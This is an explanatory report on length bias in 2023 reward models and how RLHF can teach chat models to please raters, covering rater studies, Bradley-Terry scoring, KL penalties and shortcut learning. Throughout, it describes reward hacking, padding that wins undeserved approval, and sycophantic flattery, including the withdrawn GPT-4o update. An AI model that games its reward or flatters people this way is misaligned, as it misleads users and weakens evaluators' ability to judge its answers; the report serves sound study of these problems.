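# Length bias in 2023 reward models and what it showed about pleasing raters

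## How chat models are trained on ratings, and the worry about pleasing the rater

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content warrants. In 2023 researchers found it in the people who rate chat models' answers, in the scoring models that developers train on those ratings, and in the language models that developers use to judge finished chat models. Much of the measured gain from training on human ratings also came with longer answers. These findings bore on a prediction by some AI safety researchers that a model trained on people's approval would come to please its raters, whether or not that served them, and they concerned a feature that is easy to measure.

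Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score well on a learned model of human preferences. A bias toward longer answers could enter at several points, which are easiest to see by following a single rater's choice through the whole process.

### From a rater's choice to a chat model

A chat model starts out as a language model trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention Florida's governor, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Developers therefore collect good answers written by people and train the model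 to imitate them, which produces a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the simplest kind of rating, in which a person reads a Reddit post and two summaries of it and picks the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (four answers give six pairs, nine give 36), and a collection of such pairs, each labelled with the winning answer, is called preference data. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data contained a fair amount of noise and personal taste.

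People are too slow to rate every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model (some papers say "preference model") takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used since the 1950s. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

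$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 73% that the rater picks A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, since only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula does not include the rater's reasons. If pairs of answers differ only in padding (added text that gives the reader no more useful information), and raters choose the padded answer 73% of the time, the best-fitting scores put that answer one point ahead. A correct fact that raters prefer equally often also adds one point, so the score alone does not show whether the point came from padding or from a fact.

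The last step trains the chat model itself. Developers take a copy of the SFT model, called the policy, and have it answer a new set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most RLHF studies in 2023 used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Raters don't look at the answers during this step. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels.

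Since the reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters, a policy that chases its score hard enough can end up with answers that score well and that people dislike. This is a form of reward hacking: raising the score on an imperfect reward without achieving what its designers meant it to measure. The standard guard is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's distribution of answers away from that of the SFT model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler, after a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, Stiennon and colleagues set the reward at

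$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, the fraction compares how likely the policy and the SFT model are to give that answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the SFT model loses about 0.23 points. If it scores a full point above its rivals, it still comes out ahead.

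The penalty limits how far the policy drifts, but it applies equally to drift toward padding and drift toward accuracy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed how this affects a small bias in the reward. The ideal policy under a KL penalty takes each answer's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and rescales. Suppose one in five of the SFT model's answers has a feature that adds exactly one point to the score, and nothing else affects the score. The ideal policy then shows the feature in 40% of its answers when $\beta$ is 1, and in 65% when $\beta$ is 0.5. PPO only approximates this ideal. Shapira and colleagues were interested in agreement with users, but their theorem covers any bounded measure of an answer, including word count. On their analysis, optimization enlarges a bias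 already in the reward rather than creating one.

The method still worked. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way, and for a while turning a language model into an assistant mostly meant RLHF. It is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of good examples and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Developers still rely on learned preferences for style, tone and the many questions that no program can check.

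### The worry about approval

In a 2021 guest post on the blog *Cold Takes*, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that people who train AI systems will sometimes approve of bad behaviour that looks good on the surface. She compared them to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only home-made interviews and work trials. Some candidates are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and some are schemers with agendas of their own. A child who hires the person with the best-sounding plan may well get a sycophant with a terrible plan. One of the post's examples is a financial-advice model that puts customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent.

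In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues studied language models that repeat a user's opinions back to the user. They offered a similar hypothesis, that training on approval selects for what evaluators like, which may not be what is true or useful. Cotra had in mind future models that pursue approval as a goal, but the hypothesis doesn't require that. If padding scores well, PPO will make padding more common whether or not the model has such a goal.

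The evidence at the time was mixed. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) credits Perez's group with introducing sycophancy as a bias that results from RLHF. Yet according to Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, the group's own measurements showed that large models agreed with users before any RLHF, and that RLHF neither added to the habit nor removed it. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training and found two behaviours with different origins. Every model trained only to predict text already deferred to a claim in the prompt. The habit of dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent at that stage but present in every model after further training. So raters' approval can't be the whole explanation for sycophancy, even though it is the behaviour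 people most readily attribute to that approval.

According to Cotra, optimists expected that rewarding honest answers where people can check them would tend to produce a model that is also honest where people can't. InstructGPT's results gave this view some support. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But labelers checked these answers too, so the figures cover only the errors that a labeler could catch.

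The dispute mattered in 2023 because people were arguing over whether GPT-4's good behaviour was evidence that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is tractable. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that the model's common sense and grasp of moral questions showed that one part of the problem, specifying what people value, was easier than earlier writers had claimed. If training on approval rewards whatever looks good to raters, then a model that merely pleases them would show the same good-looking behaviour as a well-aligned one, so that behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems.

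OpenAI (2022) described a mild case in the November 2022 post that launched ChatGPT, where it admitted that the model was often excessively verbose and overused certain phrases. It blamed biases in the training data ("trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive") and over-optimization, which means raising the reward model's score past the point where it still tracks what people prefer. Stiennon and colleagues had already tried to limit the effect of length on judgments of quality by keeping only those Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

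OpenAI's two explanations differ in whether trainers like the long answers. If they do, a wordy policy is giving them what they asked for, and the fault lies in how they judge. If the policy has over-optimized, its answers may be longer than any trainer would want and score well only with the reward model. The phrase "look more comprehensive" is close to a small-scale version of Cotra's worry, since it attributes the appeal to how the answer looks. But OpenAI gave no figures for either cause, and a longer answer sometimes is more comprehensive.

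Although the graders have changed since Cotra wrote, much the same worry has persisted beyond the models of 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The update had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI said it believed that its changes, taken together, had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. A year later, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) traced much of newer models' misbehaviour to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training.

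### Two uses of the word "sycophancy"

Whether a padded answer counts as sycophantic depends on the definition, and the best-known study of sycophancy, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), contains two. The body of the paper defines sycophancy as a model's seeking human approval "in unwanted ways", a usage it credits to Cotra and to Perez's group. That would cover padding if the padding wins approval that the content doesn't deserve. The abstract describes sycophancy more narrowly, as responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones, and the experiments test this narrower kind. Each puts the user's opinion, doubt or mistake into the conversation and measures whether the model goes along with it, so a model could pad every answer and still pass all of them.

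These definitions differ in more than breadth. A model can agree with a user only if the user has revealed a view, but it can write a long answer either way. The approval may also come from someone other than the user. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that their labelers had not written the prompts and might misjudge what the user wanted. A long answer can impress a contractor who is comparing it with three others but annoy the person who asked the question.

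Later writers have mostly defined sycophancy narrowly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) calls the wording about user beliefs a popular definition in the field. Shapira and colleagues reserve the word for endorsing a user's false belief, and mention the broader usage in a footnote. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats sycophancy as a large family of behaviors that includes emotional validation and mimicry, but these are all still ways of treating the user. A recent taxonomy by Ye and colleagues, summarized in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), sorts sycophancy by whether it is explicit or implicit and by whether it is aimed at the user's positions or at the user as a person, and padding is aimed at neither.

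The two ideas therefore need separate names. *Sycophancy* will mean agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *Rater-pleasing* will mean seeking the evaluator's approval in unwanted ways, through any feature of the answer. A model that has learned to pad its answers for a better score is rater-pleasing without being sycophantic. These definitions leave open whether the two habits have a common cause, and whether a reward model that gives too much credit for length should be expected to do the same for agreement.

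## What human raters preferred, and when a longer answer was a better one

The simplest test for length bias in preference data is to guess that the longer answer in each pair won. Researchers call this rule the length heuristic, and it would be right half the time if length had no connection with the choices. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to three public datasets of the kind developers use to train reward models for helpfulness.

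| Dataset | Prompts | What decides the winner | Accuracy of the length heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Open-ended questions | A paid rater's choice | 55.7% |
| Stack | Technical questions from Stack Exchange | Number of upvotes | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Conversations with an assistant | The instruction that produced each answer | 63.1% |

OpenAI's WebGPT project trained a model to answer questions using a web browser. Its dataset is the only one of the three in which paid raters chose between two answers, and the acknowledgments in *WebGPT* (2021) list contractors who supplied these comparisons. The raters only weakly preferred longer answers, since the shorter answer won about 44% of the time.

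The Stack labels come from ordinary users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The answer with more upvotes counts as the winner, though no voter had to choose between the two, and an answer can collect votes just by being posted early. The RLCD labels involve no human judgement of the answers. A language model wrote both answers, in some cases after an added instruction to be unhelpful, and the label follows the instruction. The 63.1% for RLCD, the strongest lean toward length among the datasets, therefore reflects the model's tendency to write more when prompted to be helpful.

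These effects are small on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a one-point difference in reward corresponds to a 73% preference. A reward model given only which answer was longer would best fit the WebGPT choices by scoring that answer 0.23 points higher, and the RLCD choices by scoring it 0.54 points higher. The heuristic is a crude measure, though, because it treats a five-word gap and a 200-word gap alike.

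### Summaries compared at equal length

OpenAI had run into the problem three years earlier, when Stiennon and colleagues noticed that their RLHF models wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users whose summaries served as the benchmark. Some of the raters' preference for the models might therefore have been a preference for length. To estimate how much, they fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which systems had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. They then set the length term to zero to estimate how often each system would win if the summaries were equally long.

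Correcting for length reduced the largest RLHF model's lead over the human-written summaries by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred the model about 65% of the time. Length mattered more in the comparison with the SFT model of the same size, where it explained about a third of the gap.

The same researchers looked at pairs of summaries written by a single model, which removes differences in skill between systems. On Reddit posts, labelers' choices matched the length heuristic 54% to 57% of the time. On news articles, they matched it 62% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other only 67% of the time on those articles, so counting characters predicted a labeler's choice almost as well as asking a second labeler. The researchers' own choices on Reddit posts followed the heuristic about as often as the hired labelers' did, at 55.5%, although with a margin of error of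 about four points.

None of this shows that the labelers were wrong. A summary of at most 48 tokens has little room for padding, and a few more words will often add another fact from the post. The written instructions also ranked conciseness fifth out of six qualities, well below capturing the essence of the post. When one person had improved a summary by shortening it, another labeler still preferred the improved version 76% of the time, compared with 89% when the improvement had made the summary longer.

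One result from the news articles shows how correcting for length can hide a real difference in quality. When the first three sentences of an article served as its summary, labelers rated them 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.54 for the summaries published with the articles. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and the researchers estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at equal length, so length seemed to account for most of the gap. But when the researchers read the 20 cases in which labelers had most strongly preferred the three sentences, they found that 13 of the published summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. They concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable. Omitting a key point usually makes a summary shorter, and a statistical correction then treats the omission as only a difference in length.

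Clearer instructions may be a better remedy. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI paper, asked labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget and choose the summary that used its budget better. Length then had an insignificant effect on the ratings. The project differed from the Reddit work in other ways too, so the instruction may not be the only reason. Still, the result suggests that some of the apparent preference for length arises because raters have to decide for themselves how much to value brevity.

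### Votes from the people who asked

One might expect people who ask their own questions to be less impressed by length than contractors are. Chatbot Arena offers a partial check. On this public site a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The group that ran it used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn votes into rankings, with a strength $\beta$ for each model in place of a score for each answer. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group added a term for length:

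$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here $z$ is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled. Dividing by the sum makes the same gap count for more between short answers. Before rescaling, a 20-token gap gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much length affects the votes, and similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

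Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while no formatting feature exceeded 0.031. At 0.249, one unit of $z$ raises a model's chance of beating an equally strong opponent from 50% to about 56%. The top model stayed first, but some others moved a long way. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 15th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, and to 18th when it also controlled for formatting. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th under both controls, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

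The coefficients make length and formatting look more separate than they are. Long answers tend to contain more lists, and when LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Controlling for formatting alone also moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length alone did. A more serious problem is that the analysis is observational. On a reasoning problem, working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, so the correction would take away credit the answer had earned. LMSYS gave this example and proposed randomized trials to settle the matter.

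Newer votes show the same pattern. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers comparisons that users made during their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw rates, so they also reflect which models write long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth once Scale AI controlled for length. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggested that users might associate waiting with careful thought.

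Tone matters to voters as well. In *Sentiment Control*, a follow-up from Arena, the organisation that now runs Chatbot Arena, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That result is also observational.

### The errors that raters missed

OpenAI suggested that trainers favour answers that look comprehensive. If so, they may also miss flaws in an answer that makes a good impression. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined this in two experiments.

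The researchers first asked what an overall rating measures. Four language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions, and the researchers added human-written answers for comparison. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, repetition, factual mistakes and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the prompt). A different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a Lasso regression, a method that discards factors with little predictive value, to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score.

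Six of the ten error types affected raters' preference scores, and the other four were too rare in the sample to learn much about. Refusals lowered the scores the most. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered them far less, so a single preference score under-represents these errors. Raters may have noticed them and cared little, or may not have noticed them.

The second experiment points to the latter. Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made the models write either assertively or cautiously, and in either complex or simple language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, this time in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true rates. For factual errors, leaving out refusals, the results were:

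| Style of answer | Error rate according to crowdworkers | Error rate according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most, even though they had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Assertive wording also hid repetition, which is close to padding. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of assertive answers, while the crowdworkers reported it in 1.2%.

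The researchers' own labels are not an independent standard, since the researchers had a hypothesis about the result. The sample was also small, with 300 answers for each error type, or about 60 per style if they were evenly spread. That is too few to be sure that assertive answers contained more errors than ordinary ones. The 22-point gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers is harder to explain by chance.

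Another check suggests why this happens. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked it as less factual, even though the mismatch did not make its facts less accurate. Their general impression of the answer seems to have affected how they judged each error. If so, an answer that impresses by its length might also get undeserved credit for accuracy, but the researchers did not deliberately vary length, so they could not test this. They did find that overall scores rose with length until repetition became a problem.

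Assertiveness and overall quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68), which could mean that raters reward confidence or that better answers sound more confident. Llama 2, the only model in the study trained with full RLHF, was more assertive than the others at a given level of quality. The researchers called this preliminary because the models' training also differed in other ways.

### Padding and useful detail

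The obvious objection to all talk of length bias is that longer answers often contain more. Singhal and colleagues conceded as much, writing that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize if it reflects informativeness. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, built the objection into a formula. They split the quality $Q$ of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

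$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

$D$ is *desirability*, the probability that a rater will accept the answer on grounds unrelated to length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. $H$ is *information mass*, the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with its length. On this account, when raters prefer a longer answer, they do so because it contains more information, not because it is longer.

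Most of the tests used GPT-4 to judge which of two answers was better. When the same answer was pasted three times, which added length but no information, it won less than the 50% of comparisons expected of the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Against GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, versions of about 146 words won 21% of the time and versions of about 708 words won 71%. At about 913 words, the share fell to 67%.

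Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people who worked with language models to compare answers. Concise answers beat ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time, while detailed answers won 61.6%. When the opposing answers were of similar length, concise answers won 29.6% and detailed answers won 56.0%. Matching for length therefore cut the detailed answers' margin above 50% by about half. Concise answers still usually lost, so something besides their length also counted against them.

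These results rule out the crudest version of length bias, in which any extra text helps, but they don't show that the extra information was useful. The paper measures information mass by conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much content an answer adds given the instruction, which doesn't account for what the reader needs. In one of the paper's examples, the question was whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 as a judge favoured an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. In the formula, more information always raises quality, even though most of the information in a long answer to such a question makes it worse for the reader.

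The distinction that matters is therefore between useful detail and padding, and it depends on the question and the reader. A multiple-choice question that Singhal and colleagues took from the WebGPT data can serve as an example. It asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate: clear and green glass, paper and plastic cups, iron and aluminium nails, or sand and salt. Here are three invented answers, all of them correct:

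| Answer | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The iron and aluminium nails. | 5 |
| Fuller | The iron and aluminium nails. A magnet attracts iron but not aluminium, so it lifts out the iron nails and leaves the others behind. | 24 |
| Padded | The iron and aluminium nails. This is an interesting question about magnets and mixtures. Of the four mixtures listed, the one a strong magnet will separate is the nails, so the nails are the correct choice. | 36 |

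A reader who wants to understand the result can reasonably prefer the fuller answer to the short one, though someone who only needs to fill in a quiz could reasonably prefer the short one. Both would be wrong to prefer the padded answer to the short one, because it conveys the same information in seven times as many words. For the reader who wants to understand, preferring the padded answer to the fuller one is a worse mistake, because they get more text but lose the explanation.

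The length heuristic picks the longer answer in all three pairs, but for the reader who wants an explanation, it is right only when it picks the fuller answer over the short one. A careful rater and a rater who only counts words would label that pair the same way. The heuristic's 55.7% accuracy therefore can't be read as an error rate, because some of the longer answers that won were better, and the dataset doesn't record which.

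Real answers mix the two kinds of text. Before RLHF, the model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT data answered the magnet question in five words and got it wrong, choosing the paper and plastic cups. After RLHF, it chose the nails and wrote more than 100 words about glass, cups, salt and sand, but never mentioned that magnets attract iron and not aluminium. A rater should still prefer the second answer because it is correct. But the label applies to the whole answer, so it would reward the padding along with the right choice.

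## How reward models came to score length

Each label applies to a whole answer, so a reward model can learn which features deserve credit only by comparing many pairs. Length differs in almost every pair, and in the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer answer won somewhat more than half the time. The reward models trained on those labels relied on length much more than that small majority would suggest.

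### From a slight majority to a fixed ranking

Imagine a reward model that can learn only one thing about an answer: whether it is the longer of the two. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won 55.7% of the pairs. Training looks for the score gap $g$ between the longer and the shorter answer that makes the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means maximizing

$$0.557 \, \ln \sigma(g) + 0.443 \, \ln \sigma(-g), \qquad \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

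The maximum comes where $\sigma(g)$, the predicted chance that the longer answer wins, equals the observed 55.7%. Solving for the gap gives

$$g = \ln \frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 0.23$$

The model's prediction is accurate, since it gives the longer answer a 55.7% chance of winning and the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. But the model scores the longer answer higher in every pair, even though raters chose the shorter one 44.3% of the time. If the longer answer had won 90% of the pairs, the gap between the two scores would be about 2.2, but the model would still rank the longer answer first every time.

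The size of the gap matters once developers train a policy on the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different policies. The ideal policy under a KL penalty weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 0.23 multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by about ten. The gap of 0.54 that fits the RLCD data would multiply them by more than 200.

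This example assumes that length is the only thing the model can learn. Length explains the raters' choices very poorly. Using it lowers the average training loss only from 0.693, the loss for coin-flipping, to 0.687. Recognizing correct facts or clear explanations would lower the loss much more, and real reward models could have learned to do this because they read the whole answer.

### What the reward models of 2023 had learned

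Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from Llama-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters. They measured how often each reward model's scores matched the labels on pairs left out of training. They also calculated the correlation between length and score within sets of eight generated answers to the same prompt, then averaged the correlations across sets.

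| Dataset | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of length with score | Estimated share of pairs where the longer answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 0.72 | 76% |
| Stack | 70% | 0.55 | 69% |
| RLCD | 80% | 0.67 | 73% |

The last column roughly converts each correlation into the probability that the longer of two answers scores higher, so that it can be compared with the raters' choices. If lengths and scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, this probability is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. On that assumption, the WebGPT reward model favoured the longer answer about three times in four, compared with 55.7% for the raters. The two figures come from different sets of answers, so the comparison is only approximate.

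WebGPT's labels favored longer answers the least of the three datasets, yet its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. This is probably because the model learned little besides length, since it was only about six points more accurate than a heuristic that always picks the longer answer. The Stack model beat that heuristic by about ten points, and its scores had the weakest correlation with length. RLCD doesn't fit the pattern as well, because its model was the most accurate of the three but its scores still correlated strongly with length.

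The direction of the correlation also depends on what the labels measure. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about -0.3. They found this unsurprising, since a short refusal is often the harmless answer.

A high correlation between length and score does not prove that a reward model is wrong, because the longer answers may have been better. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on summaries that labelers had improved by editing, which gets around this problem. Across all edits, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the human figure of 84.1%. But when the edit had made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while labelers preferred it 76% of the time.

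The reward model had therefore given length more weight than the labelers did, though this was barely visible in its overall score. It had also learned a good deal about content. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model picked the original 97.2% of the time.

### How the training examples taught length

To find out where the reliance on length came from, Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training. They ran each reward model through its training data five times (each full pass is called an epoch) and recorded the scores of every pair along the way. A pair's confidence is the score of the answer that won minus the score of the answer that lost, averaged over epochs two to five:

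$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{e=2}^{5} \left[ R_e(x, y^+) - R_e(x, y^-) \right]$$

Here $R_e$ is the reward model at epoch $e$, $y^+$ is the winning answer and $y^-$ is the losing one. The researchers left out the first epoch because its scores were noisy. Confidence is positive when the model favours the winning answer, zero when it favours neither, and negative when it favours the losing answer even though it has trained on that pair.

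Most pairs' scores stayed near zero and hardly changed from one epoch to the next. Singhal and colleagues concluded that reward models have trouble learning from most preference data. Part of the reason may be noise in raters' choices, since no feature of the answers will predict a label that could have gone either way. In other pairs, the preference depends on something specific, such as whether an answer explains what a magnet attracts, and learning that helps with few other pairs.

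The researchers then grouped the pairs by the model's confidence and found that the length heuristic's accuracy rose in close proportion to it. The longer answer had usually won in pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter answer in pairs it got confidently wrong, so favoring length had led to the wrong choice there. WebGPT came closest to the pattern expected from a reward model that scored only length, in which the longer answer would win every pair with positive confidence and lose every pair with negative confidence.

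The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why a weak but common feature can dominate early in training. Each pair pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's with a strength of $1 - \sigma(c)$, where $c$ is the winner's current score minus the loser's. At the start $c$ is near zero, so every pair pushes with a strength of about one half. If 100 pairs all differ in length and the longer answer wins 55.7 of them on average, the pushes toward length exceed those against it by 11.4 pairs, for a net strength of 5.7. If in five of those pairs only one answer contains a certain factual error, and the answer without it wins 90% of the time, the net push against the error is only 2. Avoiding the error predicts the winner far better than length does, but the push is smaller because so few pairs differ in this way.

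The push toward length weakens as the gap approaches 0.23, so longer training could in principle give the model time to learn the rarer features. But Singhal and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on unseen pairs stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. A seven-billion-parameter model might also be unable to recognize the factual error at all.

The analysis shows that the model's confidence tracked length, but not how often the model was right to disagree with the label. The confident errors may be partly the raters' fault. If longer answers are usually better and some labels are careless, even a good reward model would confidently disagree with the label mostly in cases where the shorter answer won. Stiennon's edited summaries are better evidence of a mistake, because the shorter version was meant to be better and most people preferred it.

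Singhal and colleagues also suspected that a small set of easy pairs was shaping the whole model. When they discarded the pairs near zero confidence and retrained on the rest, the new model showed the same overall pattern of confidence, which fits that suspicion. When they discarded the easy pairs from RLCD, confidence on the remaining pairs clustered even more tightly around zero, much as in WebGPT. Much of what the model could learn, including about length, apparently came from the easy pairs.

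### Length as a shortcut

Researchers call this kind of failure *shortcut learning*, in which a model learns a feature that predicts the labels in its training data but is not what its designers wanted it to learn. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a study from the same month as Singhal's, described length as such a shortcut. People choose an answer because of its content, but length is correlated with both the content and the choice, so a reward model can predict many choices from length without learning the reasons behind them.

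Developers usually test a reward model on pairs held back from its training dataset. This test does not catch a reliance on length, because longer answers win about as often in those pairs as in the training pairs, so favoring them still helps the model predict the winner. Shen and colleagues warned that such a model could do well on held-out data but fail once a policy begins producing new kinds of answers. More labels of the same kind may not help either. Lamparth and colleagues note that many reward functions can explain the same preference data, however large the dataset, and that the data may not distinguish an irrelevant feature from a relevant one.

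*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that length is simpler to represent in a single score than a subtler quality like conciseness. This is plausible, since a model can measure length without understanding the question, but has to know what the reader needed to judge whether an answer is concise. It would also explain why length influences reward scores so strongly even though other features better predict people's choices.

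Changing one feature at a time can expose a shortcut that held-out accuracy misses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features, including length, jargon and vagueness, while changing the rest as little as possible. They then compared which answers people and reward models chose. Averaged over the five features, people mildly disliked the exaggerated versions, with a correlation of -0.12 between having more of a feature and being chosen, while a strong reward model tended to prefer them, with a correlation of +0.36. The human figure is based on 100 pairs per feature, and exaggerating one feature may make another worse, but it is hard to explain the opposite signs by saying that longer answers are better.

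The problem persisted in October 2026, when *Selective Tie Learning* again described preference learning as prone to rewarding attributes that predict labels but not quality.

### Lower correlations on other data

Shen and colleagues found a weaker link between length and score than Singhal's group did. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two replies. The correlation between length and score was 0.39 for their reward model built on BLOOMZ, 0.28 for the one built on LLaMA and 0.18 for the one built on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. All three base models had about seven billion parameters.

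These figures aren't directly comparable with Singhal's 0.55 to 0.72. Shen and colleagues measured the correlation across evaluation data that mixes answers to different prompts. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on gaps between scores, so adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't change its fit. Such constants can obscure a correlation taken across prompts. HH-RLHF also combines helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and Singhal's harmlessness model tended to score shorter answers higher, so the effects of the two kinds of label may partly cancel out.

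The differences within Shen's own results are easier to interpret because all three models used the same data and measurement. The correlation for BLOOMZ was more than twice that for Alpaca, so how heavily a reward model relies on length depends on the model as well as the labels. A correlation such as 0.72 describes one model trained on one dataset.

All of these were small open models, and a stronger model might learn more about content and rely less on length. Singhal and colleagues tested this partially by training reward models on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was less than twice as large. Accuracy improved only slightly, and they did not report the effect on the correlation with length. Shen and colleagues said they did not know whether the bias would appear on larger datasets. The companies with the largest models in 2023 did not publish comparable measurements.

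Eisenstein and colleagues at Google showed at least that the problem wasn't limited to the Llama family or to one training run. They trained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch with different random seeds and built reward models on each. The reward models often scored unfamiliar answers differently, but they all rewarded long summaries. After RLHF against the average score of five of these reward models, summaries of Reddit posts were twice as long, although the winning summaries in the preference data had been only slightly longer than the losing ones.

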